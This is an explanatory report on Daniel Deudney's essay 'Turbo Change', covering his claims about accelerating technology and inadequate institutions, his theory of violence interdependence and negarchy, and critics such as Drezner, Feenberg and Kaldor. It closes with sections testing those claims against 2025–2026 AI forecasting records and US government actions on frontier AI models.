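# Daniel Deudney's "Turbo Change": accelerating technology, political institutions and planetary order

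## What does the "Turbo Change" essay claim?

*Turbo Change*, by Daniel Deudney, is a nine-page essay about accelerating technological change and the difficulty people and governments have keeping up with it. It appeared in June 2018 in *International Studies Review*, a journal of the International Studies Association. Deudney uses "turbo change" to mean technological change that has grown in rate, magnitude, complexity, novelty and disruptiveness together.

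The essay belongs to international relations (IR) theory, the part of political science that tries to explain how states and other actors deal with one another across borders. Realists expect states to compete for power and security because no government stands above them. Liberals think trade, shared institutions and democracy can make cooperation last. Constructivists hold that ideas and identities shape what states want.

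Deudney teaches political science at Johns Hopkins University, but he came to the subject through policy work. According to the Global Governance Forum's profile *Daniel Deudney*, he was an aide on energy and environment to Senator John Durkin of New Hampshire in the late 1970s, and a senior researcher at the Worldwatch Institute, an environmental think tank in Washington, in the early 1980s. His best-known book, *Bounding Power* (2007), recovers an older "republican" way of thinking about security, in which people protect themselves by placing mutual limits on violent power. *Dark Skies* (2020) argues against colonizing and militarizing outer space.

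"Turbo Change" was published as part of a set of articles on change in world politics. IDSA, a defence research institute in New Delhi, lists T.V. Paul of McGill University as the association's president for 2016–2017. He presided over a convention on the theme "Understanding Change in World Politics". According to the call for papers, much of IR theory was badly equipped to understand change at all. PONARS Eurasia (2017), a network of scholars, published a dispatch from the meeting whose writer usually found such themes empty but thought that people meant it this time. Paul then announced a "special presidential issue" of the journal, and later recommended volume 20, issue 2, which includes Deudney's essay, for its articles on change in world politics. The convention panels described in the dispatch dealt mostly with power passing from one state to another, while Deudney looked to technology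 as the source of change.

This account of the essay is based on its dense, five-sentence abstract, not the full nine pages. Deudney's other texts fill the gaps, chiefly Theory Talks' *Theory Talk #60*, a long 2013 interview in which he discusses many of the same ideas and explains *Bounding Power*. *Dark Skies* gives an idea of how his thinking developed afterwards. Neither shows for certain how he defended a given claim in 2018.

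### The claims in order

The abstract contains eight claims:

1. A civilization built on machines, and driven by ever faster discovery and invention, has spread across the globe.
2. Its spread has made change in human affairs faster, larger, more complex, more novel and more disruptive.
3. The increase is visible in violence, in the environment and in information.
4. People still have only a limited ability to forecast, assess and explain what is happening.
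5. Institutions lack the capacity to adjust to it.
6. IR theorists have paid too little attention to how humans interact with the material world.
7. A revived and broadened "historical materialism", which Deudney also calls neoclassical geopolitics, can offer some practical insight.
8. "Global village" and "spaceship Earth" are poor pictures of the planet's situation, and a mat of debris drifting down a narrowing river is a better one.

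### How change has grown

Deudney uses "machine civilization" to mean the way of life, now worldwide, that is built on science-based machines. In the Theory Talks interview, he treats its spread as the main story of the last five centuries and credits machines with making the human world global. He adds that the process is accelerating, which is a stronger claim than saying it is fast. If inventions arrive at a steady rate, a regulator that needs ten years to revise its rules will stay ten years' worth of inventions behind, and can perhaps adapt to that. But if the rate keeps rising, the number of inventions its rules don't cover will keep growing.

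Deudney does not define the five kinds of growth in the abstract, so this report uses their ordinary meanings. The examples that follow are this report's, not his.

Rate is how much changes in a given time. The telephone took most of a century to reach nearly every American home, while the smartphone reached most American adults in under ten years. Magnitude is the size of the effect. In August 1945, one aircraft with one bomb did damage to Hiroshima that would otherwise have taken a couple of hundred bombers. The blackout of August 2003 illustrates complexity, because many parts interacted in ways the operators could not see until it was over. Power lines sagged into trees in Ohio, an alarm program failed, and some fifty million people in the United States and Canada lost electricity.

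Novelty is the degree to which past experience stops being a guide. For example, when Sputnik passed over foreign countries in 1957, no treaty settled whether a state's airspace extended as high as an orbit. Disruptiveness is how much of existing life a change displaces. The shipping container emptied the old docks of London and Manhattan within a generation and eliminated the dockers' jobs.

The container also shows that the five don't have to rise together. It is a steel box with little novelty or complexity, yet it disrupted whole neighbourhoods, while a particle accelerator is among the most novel and complex machines and disrupts almost nobody. Evidence that one of the five has grown is therefore not evidence that the others have. A count of new products measures rate at best, and if there were more inventions each year but each mattered less, only part of the claim would be true. Deudney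 claims that all five have risen, which is a lot to show, and the abstract contains no measurement of any of them.

In Deudney's first sentence, machines change and human affairs change with them. Drezner (2019), in *Technological change and international relations*, argued that the influence runs both ways, because the state of world politics affects how fast technology develops. He also described every technological change as a redistribution of wealth that creates winners and losers, which helps explain why disruption becomes political so quickly. Neither point counts against the increase itself, but if Drezner is right, rivalry between governments may be a cause of turbo change as well as something it upsets.

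### Violence, environment, information

Deudney's other work covers his three domains unevenly. He has written about violence for decades, mostly about nuclear weapons. In the Theory Talks interview, he calls the rocket's role in speeding up nuclear attack the most consequential result of space activity so far, and notes that histories of the space age tend to leave it out. The environment is his other long-standing subject.

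One of Deudney's examples involves both weapons and pollution. Scientists did not appreciate how much radioactive fallout a nuclear explosion near the ground would produce until the first hydrogen bomb tests in the early 1950s. Research then showed that living things concentrate some of the radioactive material, and parents learned that it was turning up in their children's teeth. Public pressure helped bring about the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which banned nuclear testing in the atmosphere, underwater and in space.

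Information is the least developed of the three. The interview has remarks on speed and interconnection but no sustained treatment of computing or communications, and Deudney mentions neither AI nor biotechnology in the essay's abstract. Describing them as turbo change therefore applies the essay's idea rather than reporting what it says, though it fits the direction of his later work. In a review of *Dark Skies*, the engineer Kenneth Roy (2020) lists artificial intelligence, genetic engineering, nanotechnology and the merging of humans with machines among the dangers that worry Deudney in the book.

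Roy, an advocate of space settlement, agrees that the dangers are real but objects that they have little to do with space. He argues that these technologies are so useful that someone will develop them anyway, unless a totalitarian world government prevents it. He was criticizing the book, but his argument also matters for the essay. If the advantage of being first to use a technology drives the acceleration, better foresight alone will not slow it.

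### Foresight and institutions

Deudney writes that the human capacity to forecast, assess and explain remains "limited". Forecasting means saying what is coming, assessing means judging how good or bad it would be, and explaining means saying why it happened. He does not claim that people have got worse at any of these. On this reading, the problem is that there is now more to understand and people's understanding has not kept up.

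The clearest example in the Theory Talks interview is nuclear war. Deudney says the two most important questions are how likely someone is to use nuclear weapons and what would follow if they did. Nobody has good grounds for a confident answer to either, yet every decision about nuclear weapons depends on some estimate of both. If that is true of a technology that governments had by then studied for nearly seventy years, it is hard to expect better answers about newer ones. The fallout episode is a partial counterexample, because people acted on the assessment even though it came late.

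Deudney's complaint about institutions has two versions. In 2013 he said that practices and structures inherited from an earlier, less connected world had not caught up with the present one. In 2018 he says that the *capacity* to adjust is inadequate. This is a worse problem, because an outdated institution that is good at reform can be fixed by carrying out the reforms. Only the essay's abstract makes this second claim. The test ban is again an awkward case, because governments did change their behaviour, about a decade after the first hydrogen bomb and eighteen years after Hiroshima. Whether that was adequate depends on how much time there was to spare. Deudney tries to make such judgements less impressionistic with his theory of fit and misfit, which concerns whether institutions suit the material conditions they work in.

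Deudney blames the public as well as officials. In the interview, he says his years in Congress persuaded him that most of American democracy's problems stem from the limits and corruptions of the people themselves. Officials who fail to act on a new danger may be doing roughly what voters asked for.

### The quarrel with IR theory

Deudney charges that IR neglects the material world. Realists write about weapons all the time, but he argues that they treat them case by case, with no general account of how material conditions affect politics. An article on E-IR, an international relations website, quotes him on the habit of treating technologies as "just our handy tools". In the Theory Talks interview he says that everyone pays lip service to the importance of technology, that most IR scholars are content to leave it to technicians, and that separating geography into its own university department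 made things worse.

Deudney's best evidence is *Social Theory of International Politics*, by the leading constructivist, Alexander Wendt. The book at first explains world politics almost entirely through ideas and gives material things a marginal role. But when Wendt later explains why states might be drawing together, he relies heavily on nuclear weapons and climate change, which he presents as a "common fate." The criticism is fair, though it applies to only one book.

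The charge is also milder than it first looks. Deudney concedes in the same interview that scholars of nuclear weapons, space and the environment kept theorizing about material things. His complaint is that the centre of the discipline lacks a systematic treatment of them. Drezner's article on a century of technological change in world politics, published a year after the essay, is the sort of work one would cite against him. A reader could side with Drezner here and still accept everything the essay claims about the world outside universities.

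Deudney words his remedy modestly, saying that his kind of historical materialism may yield "some practical insight". The term comes from Marx, but Deudney uses it more broadly to mean the study of which political arrangements work in which material conditions. He starts from needs that he takes to be fixed in human nature, such as safety from violence and a habitable environment, and asks what people would have to do to meet them under present conditions. He says explicitly in the interview that such arguments are not mainly meant to explain the past or predict the future. This matters for the essay's coherence, because recommending a method that depended on good forecasts would sit badly with his claim, a page or two earlier, that forecasts are weak.

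The essay closes with a claim about architectonic metaphors, which are pictures of how the whole world is put together. Deudney is partly disagreeing with his own earlier views. His *Bounding Power* has "global village" in its subtitle, and in 2013 he recalled how strongly a line in Buckminster Fuller's *Operating Manual for Spaceship Earth* had struck him. By 2018 he found both the "global village" and "Spaceship Earth" images deficient.

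### Which claims depend on which

Political institutions can be inadequate because some past change outgrew them, even if change is no longer accelerating. If invention nearly stopped tomorrow, the nuclear arsenals would still exist, and so would Deudney's doubt that states can live with them safely under present arrangements. Disproving the acceleration would therefore leave much of his political worry in place.

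Poor foresight and poor adjustment can also occur separately. Climate scientists projected global warming fairly accurately decades ago, but governments were still slow to respond. A fire brigade does useful work without forecasting which house will burn. Better forecasts would therefore not show that institutions had improved, and institutions could get better at responding without them.

A reader can accept Deudney's claim that political institutions lag and remain undecided about machine civilization and all five kinds of growth. For example, Kaldor (2018), in *Cycles in world politics*, the essay printed just before Deudney's in the same issue, also argued that political institutions had fallen out of step, but with economic and social change. She wrote that war often brought about the restructuring in similar periods in the past, and that today's wars are much less likely to do so. She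 looked to social movements and new forms of communication as the main agents of change.

Deudney's metaphor of a narrowing "river-of-no-return" implies that humanity cannot go back to an earlier condition and that its room for manoeuvre is shrinking. These claims need evidence beyond the rest of the list, because fast, large and disruptive change need not be irreversible or reduce humanity's options. People have sometimes abandoned a technology or repaired the damage it did.

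## How can new technology make political institutions obsolete?

New technology can make an institution obsolete even when the institution is run as well as before. Town walls kept people safe for centuries, until attackers brought cannon that could knock them down. The walls were still as thick and the town council as competent, but the walls no longer gave the same protection. In "Turbo Change", Deudney describes this kind of problem as a misfit between material forces and social practices, structures and identities.

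### Needs, conditions and fit

Deudney explains his reasoning most fully in the Theory Talks interview. He starts from what he calls a mixed ontology, or account of what kinds of thing exist. Ideas and material things are both real, neither can be reduced to the other, and any explanation of politics has to combine them in some way. In his own version, people act between two natures: human nature, which gives them fixed needs for safety and a habitable environment, and the material world, which keeps changing because it includes machines and infrastructure as well as geography and ecology. Practices, political structures, ideas and identities fit when they meet those needs in the conditions of the time.

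Calling an institution obsolete in this sense requires identifying the need it no longer meets and the physical change responsible. Showing that a government is slow is not enough, because an institution can be slow and still suit its conditions, or fast and unsuited to them.

Deudney takes part of this argument from the American philosopher John Dewey, whose *The Public and Its Problems* (1927) he considers the most important book in twentieth-century political thought. By a "public" Dewey meant, roughly, a group of people with a stake in the same problem. Industry created new publics, and Dewey thought the political task was to find forms of community and government that suited them. For example, the towns downstream of a chemical plant that pollutes a river form a public, even if they lie in three countries and share no court or council with the authority to stop the pollution.

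Deudney thinks scholars stopped reasoning like this over the last two centuries, as they came to explain social outcomes by social causes alone. One of the several reasons he gives is that the Industrial Revolution gave people so many new choices that nature seemed to matter less. Writers on geopolitics around 1900 still considered the material world, but Deudney (2000), in *Geopolitics as theory*, called their work deterministic and theoretically unsophisticated.

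Deudney adapted Marx's argument that the forces of production, meaning tools, techniques and labour, affect which ways of organizing an economy can last. He replaced these with "forces of destruction", which combine geography and technology. These forces determine which "modes of protection", or recurring ways of keeping people safe, will work.

### When anarchy stops being tolerable

According to the same article, people can be safe from violence for two reasons. Violence may be physically scarce where they live, because possible attackers are few, distant or badly armed, or political restraints may hold back attackers who could do a great deal of harm. New weapons and faster transport end the scarcity, leaving only political restraints to protect people. If nobody built those restraints because they weren't needed before, the old institutions become inadequate even though they haven't changed.

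Deudney measures this by "violence interdependence", the extent to which actors can harm one another, which he grades as absent, weak, strong or intense. The interview gives no thresholds between the grades, but history offers rough examples. Violence interdependence was absent between the Spanish and the Aztecs before ships crossed the Atlantic, because neither could harm the other. It was weak between sea raiders and the coasts they attacked every few summers. Neighbouring European kingdoms in the eighteenth century are a fair example of strong interdependence, since they could take provinces from each other over months or years. By the 1960s it was intense between the United States and the Soviet Union, which could destroy each other within hours.

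In international relations, anarchy means that no government stands above the parties, not that there is chaos. Deudney argues that anarchy is tolerable, if sometimes nasty, when violence interdependence is weak or strong, and he calls this "second anarchy". Anarchy with intense violence interdependence, which he calls "first anarchy", is incompatible with security, so people in it need a common government. In *Bounding Power*, Deudney adds that the area of intense violence interdependence, and so the area that needs common government, has grown over time, and that nuclear weapons have extended it to the whole planet.

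Thomas Hobbes drew a similar distinction in *Leviathan* (1651). Individuals without a government live in misery because even the weakest can kill the strongest, while kings with no government above them can still protect their subjects' work. Deudney complains that modern theorists dropped this distinction. Realists leave degrees of vulnerability out of their writing on anarchy and violence, and liberals say little about violence when they write about interdependence.

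Many strategists would reject the step from "intense" to "incompatible with security". One group, which Deudney labels "deterrence statists", thinks that a state with enough nuclear weapons to retaliate is safe because nobody will dare attack it, and that this doesn't require a vast arsenal. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. This is evidence for their view, and it makes a yearly risk of nuclear war as high as ten per cent very hard to believe, but it doesn't rule out a yearly risk of one per cent. At that risk, the world would still have had about a 45 per cent chance of getting through eighty years without a nuclear war (0.99 to the power of 80), and a nuclear war in the next eighty years would be more likely than not.

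### Leaving anarchy without a world state

Deudney doesn't want a world state, though one looks like the obvious remedy if the whole planet is now a first anarchy. He argues in *Bounding Power* that a government can threaten its own people as severely as first anarchy does, and that both extremes fail to restrain violence against the human body.

Deudney therefore adds a third kind of order, negarchy, in which mutual restraints keep the members out of both anarchy and hierarchy. IR scholars usually picture a line from pure anarchy to pure hierarchy, where every step away from anarchy is a step towards somebody's rule. Deudney draws a triangle with negarchy at the third corner, so states could in principle give up a good deal of their freedom to harm one another without handing it to a single ruler.

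Deudney's historical example of negarchy is the United States between 1787 and 1861. The federal government had no monopoly of legitimate force, since the states kept militias, but the states were not independent enough to count as a system of separate countries. The example illustrates negarchy well, but it is worrying because it ended in civil war.

Deudney concludes that security in the nuclear age requires a mutually restraining world government. In the interview he describes it as a compound republican union built around strong arms control, and says it would not be a world state. Craig, in *Solving the Nuclear Dilemma*, contrasts this with a "Weberian" school, named after the sociologist Max Weber, who defined the state by its monopoly of legitimate force. Weberians think only an authoritative world state would solve the problem.

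The dispute is largely about cheating. If one member of a republican union secretly keeps its warheads, the others need some way to stop it. Any means that reliably works against a nuclear power starts to resemble the monopoly of force that Deudney wants to avoid, but without one the members are still in anarchy. Deudney would say that a world state has the same problem in a worse form, since nobody would be left to restrain it. Both objections seem partly right, which may be why neither school has won.

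### Two modes of protection

Deudney's two modes of protection differ most in how their users treat weapons.

| | Real-state mode | Republican federal mode |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment of weapons | Concentrate, mobilize and use them | Demobilize them and slow them down |
| Relations between members | Stronger parties bind weaker ones | Members bind one another |
| Resulting political order | Anarchy and hierarchy | Republics and unions of states |
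| Conditions in which it works | Violence is scarce and slow | Violence is abundant and fast |

In the real-state mode, a state protects itself in the ordinary way, by raising an army. This works where violence is scarce and slow, because a defender has time to see an attack coming and can lose the first battle without losing the country. Neither is true of a nuclear missile that crosses an ocean in half an hour. Building more missiles does not stop incoming ones, and being ready to fire quickly makes a false alarm more dangerous. *The Arsenal and the Ballot Box* reaches the related conclusion that democracies can avoid secrecy and concentrated executive power in nuclear policy, but cannot adequately control nuclear war because it is too fast and destructive.

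In the 2000 article, Deudney proposed that the republican federal mode works badly where violence is scarce and slow, so he does not claim that republics are always better. His own American example fits this claim poorly, because the union of 1787 lasted for decades in an age of muskets and sailing ships. Perhaps the Atlantic explains the union's survival, since a country with an ocean between itself and its strongest enemies can manage with a weak central army. But if so, geography and technology have to be considered separately, and "scarce and slow" is too coarse a description of the conditions.

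Deudney draws his answer about nuclear weapons from four schools of thought that the usual Cold War debate left out. They are the world-government advocates of the late 1940s, popular movements that accused states of acting against the public's security, abolitionists such as the writer Jonathan Schell, and theorists of "omniviolence", in which nuclear weapons leak to non-state actors whom threats cannot readily deter. Deterrence works on an attacker who can be located and has something to lose, so a state can double its arsenal without becoming any safer from a group that meets neither condition.

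An essay in Nautilus credits Deudney with the word and applies it to biological, nano- and cyber-technologies as well. As more people become able to do great harm, the case for watching everybody gets stronger, and a government that watches everybody is close to the hierarchy that Deudney fears. He needs a form of mutual restraint that applies to individuals without creating that hierarchy, which is harder than restraining a handful of nuclear states.

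### What the test ban shows

The atmospheric test ban of 1963 is the best case for the claim that institutions can catch up with new technology. But governments had recognized the danger of atomic weapons well before fallout became a concern. In November 1945, three months after Hiroshima, the United States, Britain and Canada called for international action to prevent the destructive use of atomic energy, but no system of international control followed.

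In the 1950s scientists, and then the public, learned about fallout from nuclear tests. Deudney calls this "natural learning", to distinguish it from the "social learning" by which rival governments come to understand each other. In Dewey's terms, the tests had created a new public of exposed families on both sides of the Cold War, who could see that they had a stake without knowing any theory of deterrence.

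The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty supports the claim that governments can change what they do when people learn about a physical effect, the effect reaches ordinary households, and the remedy leaves national power mostly alone. The treaty did leave that power mostly alone, since the nuclear powers that signed it moved their tests underground and kept building weapons, while France and China refused to sign and went on testing in the atmosphere. It did a lot for a habitable environment but much less for security from violence, the two needs that Deudney starts from. Fallout was only one cause of the treaty, along with others such as the fright of the Cuban missile crisis the year before.

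Deudney's second and larger case comes from the 1970s and 1980s, when scientists warned that a nuclear war could destroy much of the ozone layer and fill the air with enough dust and smoke to cause a "nuclear winter". Schell's *The Fate of the Earth* brought such findings to many readers. Deudney believes that this knowledge played a significant part in ending the Cold War, though he admits that his view differs from conventional accounts. The claim is plausible but much harder to establish than the one about the test ban, because the Soviet Union had so many other troubles at the time.

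Whatever caused the gains, they have not proved permanent. Perkovich, in *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*, writes that the arms control regime that helped end the Cold War may be irreparable. He blames domestic politics that punish compromise, along with new technologies and competition among more than two powers. An institution that once suited its conditions can therefore become obsolete when they change again.

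Lewis-Jones (2025), in *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security*, argues that states' attachment to their self-image obstructs a common security arrangement, though a change in that self-image could make one possible. Deudney had already called for theorists to work out which identities suit a planet-wide situation and how to spread them quickly, and he would centre the new story of identity on the Earth.

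### Is this technological determinism?

Deudney's theory that weapons determine which governments work can sound like technological determinism, the view that machines develop by a logic of their own and society has to follow. He defends the theory as a guide to what should be done rather than a forecast. On his account, nuclear weapons make the real-state mode dangerous but do not force anyone to abandon it, and for the most part nobody has.

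The other half of the objection concerns where the technology comes from. In Feenberg and McCarthy's *Technology, culture and critical theory* (2023), the philosopher Andrew Feenberg argues that technical reasons alone never select a design. He works in critical theory, which looks for the power relations behind arrangements that seem neutral. Gas and electric refrigerators seemed about equally good at first, and some people preferred gas. Electric ones won largely because the electrical industry was more concentrated and had more political influence, and developers built new housing without gas lines. If design is already political, "material conditions" are partly the result of earlier political choices, and a theorist who takes them as given may understate the responsibility of the people who made those choices.

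McCarthy asked Feenberg about a "global machine-based civilisation", though Feenberg was not discussing Deudney. He thought the idea made sense as long as one allows for the different cultures that contribute to it. The Japanese, for instance, took the fax machine, a large and expensive Western office device, and made it small and cheap enough for consumers. He also expected such a civilization to be full of mistakes, which would provoke protest and force it to keep reforming. For example, the car industry resisted public demands for cleaner city air until legislation forced it to act, and automotive engineers now take that concern into account.

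The two positions are closer than they first appear. Deudney's republican federal mode involves dismantling some weapons and slowing down the rest, and he says arms control movements are essentially about alternative ways of ordering the material world. He can accept that politics shaped the missile and still insist that, once thousands of missiles exist, some institutions will handle them better than others.

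Deudney and Feenberg disagree about timing. Feenberg expects most public intervention to come after the fact, through protests, lawsuits and boycotts, because people rarely form an opinion on a technology until it has affected them. He doubts that such intervention should have a formal institution. His view is reasonable for refrigerators and exhaust fumes, and it also fits the campaign against nuclear fallout, which did its harm slowly enough for people to object. But Deudney has the better argument for harms like a full nuclear war, which would leave few people to respond afterward, so the restraints have to exist beforehand.

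### Who changes the institutions?

Deudney replies to the charge of determinism that his theory is about what people ought to do. If it is only about that, it cannot explain why they would do it. People can need new institutions and still fail to create them, as they did after 1945.

Kaldor emphasises social movements and new forms of communication. In Peace Magazine's *Seeing the World as Mary Kaldor* (2025), she attributes the mismatch between institutions and economies to a difference in pace. Markets change economies constantly, while political institutions change either very slowly or in sudden bursts, so the gap between them widens until it can't be sustained. She calls the periods that follow "experimental junctures", when politicians don't know what to do and try things, some of them disastrous. They draw their experiments from ideas already circulating in civil society. When a movement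 wins, its ideas become institutions, as the labour movement's did in trade unions and social democratic parties.

Kaldor also differs from Deudney on what institutions have failed to fit. In *Imagining Global Governance*, she writes that present institutions date from an era of mass production, cheap oil, cars and high military spending. She criticizes an economic model and the states organized around it, while Deudney is concerned with the physical ability to do harm. Either problem could be solved without solving the other, since a fairer world economy, for example, could still have nuclear missiles on alert.

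The two accounts fit together best on the campaign against fallout. Deudney can explain why there was something to campaign about in the 1950s but not in 1945, and Kaldor can explain how a campaign gets into government policy. They also agree, for different reasons, that war no longer reliably clears away old institutions. Kaldor argues that the world wars drew in whole populations and restructured their societies, whereas today's "new wars" are fragmented, persistent and profitable for a few, and tend to entrench existing arrangements. In Deudney's account, a war big enough to remove the old order might now kill the people who would have to build a new one.

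Movements are the remaining option, but Kaldor doesn't claim they will succeed. In 2025 she thought the most likely outcome was long-lasting violence, and she placed her own hopes in the European Union adopting a very different strategy.

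## Are AI and biotechnology outrunning forecasts and institutions?

Deudney wrote "Turbo Change" before most of the evidence about today's AI existed. Later developments in AI and biotechnology can test his claims that change is accelerating, that people forecast it badly, and that institutions fail to adjust. He did not propose this test and might object that two technologies are a small sample of what he calls machine civilization.

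### Is change accelerating?

The geographer Danny Dorling argues in *Slowdown* (2020) that most social and economic change is slowing down. He rejects the idea that the "great acceleration" will continue. Researchers use that term for the steep rise, from around 1950, in population, GDP, energy use, travel, dam building, greenhouse gas emissions and much else. Economic growth was fastest between 1950 and 1973, and Dorling finds the same slowdown in many other trends, including the debts people take on, the books they buy and the number of children they have. Dale summarizes this case before disputing it in *The great acceleration*, a long essay from Brunel University London.

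Something can slow down in this sense while still growing. The world's population grows every year, but it will probably peak this century because fertility is falling. Dorling's figures therefore count against any claim that everything is speeding up. They count less against Deudney, because he is concerned with what machines do to violence, the environment and information, and a falling birth rate is little evidence about any of those.

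Dorling's predictions about violence and the environment have been less accurate. He expected fewer epidemics, but as Dale points out, his book was at the printers when Covid emerged. He thought the threat of nuclear war was receding because the nuclear states had begun to decommission their weapons, but two years later Russia invaded Ukraine and threatened to use nuclear weapons.

Dale agrees with Dorling that the great acceleration is nearing its limits, partly because there are only so many big rivers to dam, but he doesn't agree that stability will follow. Dorling treats rising emissions as the main exception to the slowdown and is reassured that change has been linear throughout his lifetime. Dale compares him to a passenger in a car heading for a cliff who checks the rear-view mirror and sees that they are still on the road. Steady change in the past is poor evidence of future stability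 in a system that has a tipping point. An ice sheet, for example, can withstand decades of gradual warming and then pass a point after which it keeps shrinking even if the warming stops.

Dale is less convincing when he says that emissions are accelerating. Annual carbon dioxide emissions grew more slowly in the 2010s than in the 2000s. But his argument doesn't need them to accelerate, because carbon dioxide accumulates in the atmosphere. If emissions levelled off tomorrow, people would still add as much next year as they did this year. The environment can therefore become more dangerous even while growth in emissions slows, and Deudney's worry could be right even if "accelerating" is the wrong word.

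AI provides stronger evidence of acceleration, though the most quoted numbers are hard to interpret. FrontierMath is a set of extremely hard mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the best score was 2 per cent when forecasters made their predictions for 2025, or 24 per cent counting OpenAI's o3 model, and it reached 40.7 per cent by the end of that year. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that the best score had reached 94 per cent by September 2026.

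The score rose by 39 percentage points in 2025 and by 53 in the first nine months of 2026, so progress sped up by that measure. It slowed when measured in doublings, because the score doubled more than four times in 2025 and could hardly double again once it had passed 50 per cent. The comparison also changes if it starts from o3's 24 per cent. A test with a maximum score can show that AI has become very good at something, but it is a poor way to tell whether progress is accelerating.

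A measure with no ceiling works better. METR, an evaluation organization, estimates the length of the software tasks that AI can complete in 80 per cent of attempts, measured by how long a skilled person would take. Most forecasters expected this "time horizon" to reach three hours by the end of 2026, but it did so in April. Todd says that AI capabilities have improved faster since 2024 than they did before. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend would last, but it has. This is acceleration in the strict sense, though only in one technology and over a couple of years.

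Deudney's claim is about human affairs, however, where AI has had smaller effects so far and has not yet changed most people's working lives. It assisted with 5.7 per cent of work tasks at the end of 2025, and Todd saw no large effect on GDP or employment by October 2026. In the essay's terms, AI's novelty has risen very fast and its disruptiveness much less, though this could change quickly.

Meisel (2024), in *Accelerating change but not necessarily an inflection point*, warns policymakers not to overlook the "tremendous continuity" that accompanies change. People who hear too often that this time is different may stop listening, even when it is true. The evidence from AI and from Dorling's statistics fits this mix of change and continuity better than it fits a general acceleration. Many things are slowing while some accelerate, though the accelerating ones may still matter more.

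### How well did forecasters do?

Todd, a writer on AI and careers, compared 18 months of predictions with what had happened by October 2026. The predictions came from superforecasters (people with the best record of predicting geopolitical events), AI researchers, the heads of AI companies, and Todd himself. Epoch AI made a similar comparison for a survey about 2025 alone. The table combines results from both.

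| What people forecast | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, end of 2025 (survey median) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Score on OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, end of 2025 (survey median) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Share of work tasks assisted by AI, end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 4% | 5.7% |
| Score on FrontierMath, end of 2026 (Todd) | 32% | 94% by September |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $90 billion | $100 billion by July |
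| AI solves a famous open mathematics problem (median AI researcher) | About 2054 | September 2026 |

The last row shows the most embarrassing forecast. In December 2024, more than a thousand researchers who had published at leading AI conferences estimated when AI would solve an open problem of the kind that carries a Millennium Prize. They were off by about 28 years. Todd had given it a 7 per cent chance of happening by the end of 2027.

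Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most. AI researchers came closer but still underestimated it. Only the heads of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and Todd found that one could largely correct for this by assuming that anything they promised in six months would take six to eighteen months. *AI 2027*, a scenario that many readers took for science fiction when it came out in 2025, was among the most accurate forecasts. Events have moved at 70 to 90 per cent of the speed it described.

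Todd's scoring has obvious weaknesses. He chose which forecasts to count, graded his own, and scored several before their deadlines. At least one of his, a median of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026, may still prove too high. When thousands of people publish predictions, some will be right by luck, so former Google chief Eric Schmidt's correct call on mathematics in July 2025 isn't much evidence that he is good at forecasting. Still, the main finding, that nearly every miss was in the same direction, doesn't depend on any single forecast.

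That pattern supports Deudney less than it appears to. The errors leaned one way, and specialists beat generalists. If people were generally unable to forecast AI, one would expect errors in both directions and little benefit from knowing the subject. Most forecasters also correctly expected that AI would have no large effect on GDP or jobs by now. Epoch AI found that the median forecasts for 2025 were mostly close. The one clear exception was a cybersecurity test called Cybench, on which forecasters were 20 points too low.

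Forecasters can correct a bias once they find it. Todd traced his own underestimates to two mistakes. He had set many predictions halfway between the faster trend and the older, slower one. He had also misread benchmark scores, on which a rise from 2 to 4 per cent can represent as much progress as a rise from 10 to 20. He had fixed both mistakes by the end of 2025, and his forecasts improved.

Deudney could reply that the good forecasts were little help to governments if nobody could tell at the time which ones to believe. In early 2025, a careful official would have trusted the superforecasters, who had the best record, and discounted company executives, who had products to sell. Both choices were reasonable, but both would have misled the official.

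Deudney could also say that most of these forecasters were predicting test scores and revenue. His complaint covers assessing and explaining as well as forecasting. Someone who correctly predicted a score of 94 per cent on FrontierMath would still not know what people would do with such a machine or how much harm it might cause.

### How quickly did governments act on AI?

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on the most advanced AI models. It told the national security agencies to build a classified test of how capable a model is in cyber operations, and then to design a voluntary framework under which developers could ask whether an unreleased model qualified (Reddy, 2026, *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*). In *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) thought the order contained the basic structure of a workable system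 but regretted that it was not mandatory.

Ten days later, on June 12, the Commerce Department took a far more forceful step, using export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1 (Conner 2026, *The Many Open Questions*). The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, called the measure a "chaotic" ban on foreigners using the new Claude Fable 5. On June 26 OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would at first offer its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited number of government-vetted users (Stratfor 2026, *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing*).

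The administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). In mid-October, Conner was still asking which models the framework covered, who was allowed to read it, and whether it stopped companies from sharing models with other governments.

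On September 29, AI companies signed voluntary commitments with the White House. Reuters reported in December that six companies had until December 31 to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors, with minimum standards for internal controls due a month later. At the end of November, the British Prime Minister's Office proposed a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight of AI, to be pursued during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027.

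The government moved quickly from the order to the action against Anthropic. It could do so because export controls already existed, and officials needed no new law to apply them to an AI model. If institutional lag means only that governments take too long to react, the US government's response in June 2026 is a counterexample.

The action may not have been adequate. A ban on foreign users does little about dangerous users in the United States. Companies can't prepare for a rule they can't read, and outsiders can't check whether officials apply it evenly. The government could reasonably keep the cyber test itself secret, since publishing it would show attackers what the government fears most, but that hardly justifies hiding which models the framework covers.

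Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the result an arbitrary form of licensing imposed after the fact, and voiced a suspicion that the administration was punishing Anthropic for insisting on limits to the military use of its models. That suspicion may be wrong, but if there were a published standard, one could check by comparing the model with it. Anthropic had argued that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, so the dispute was more about how the government intervened than about whether it should have the power to do so.

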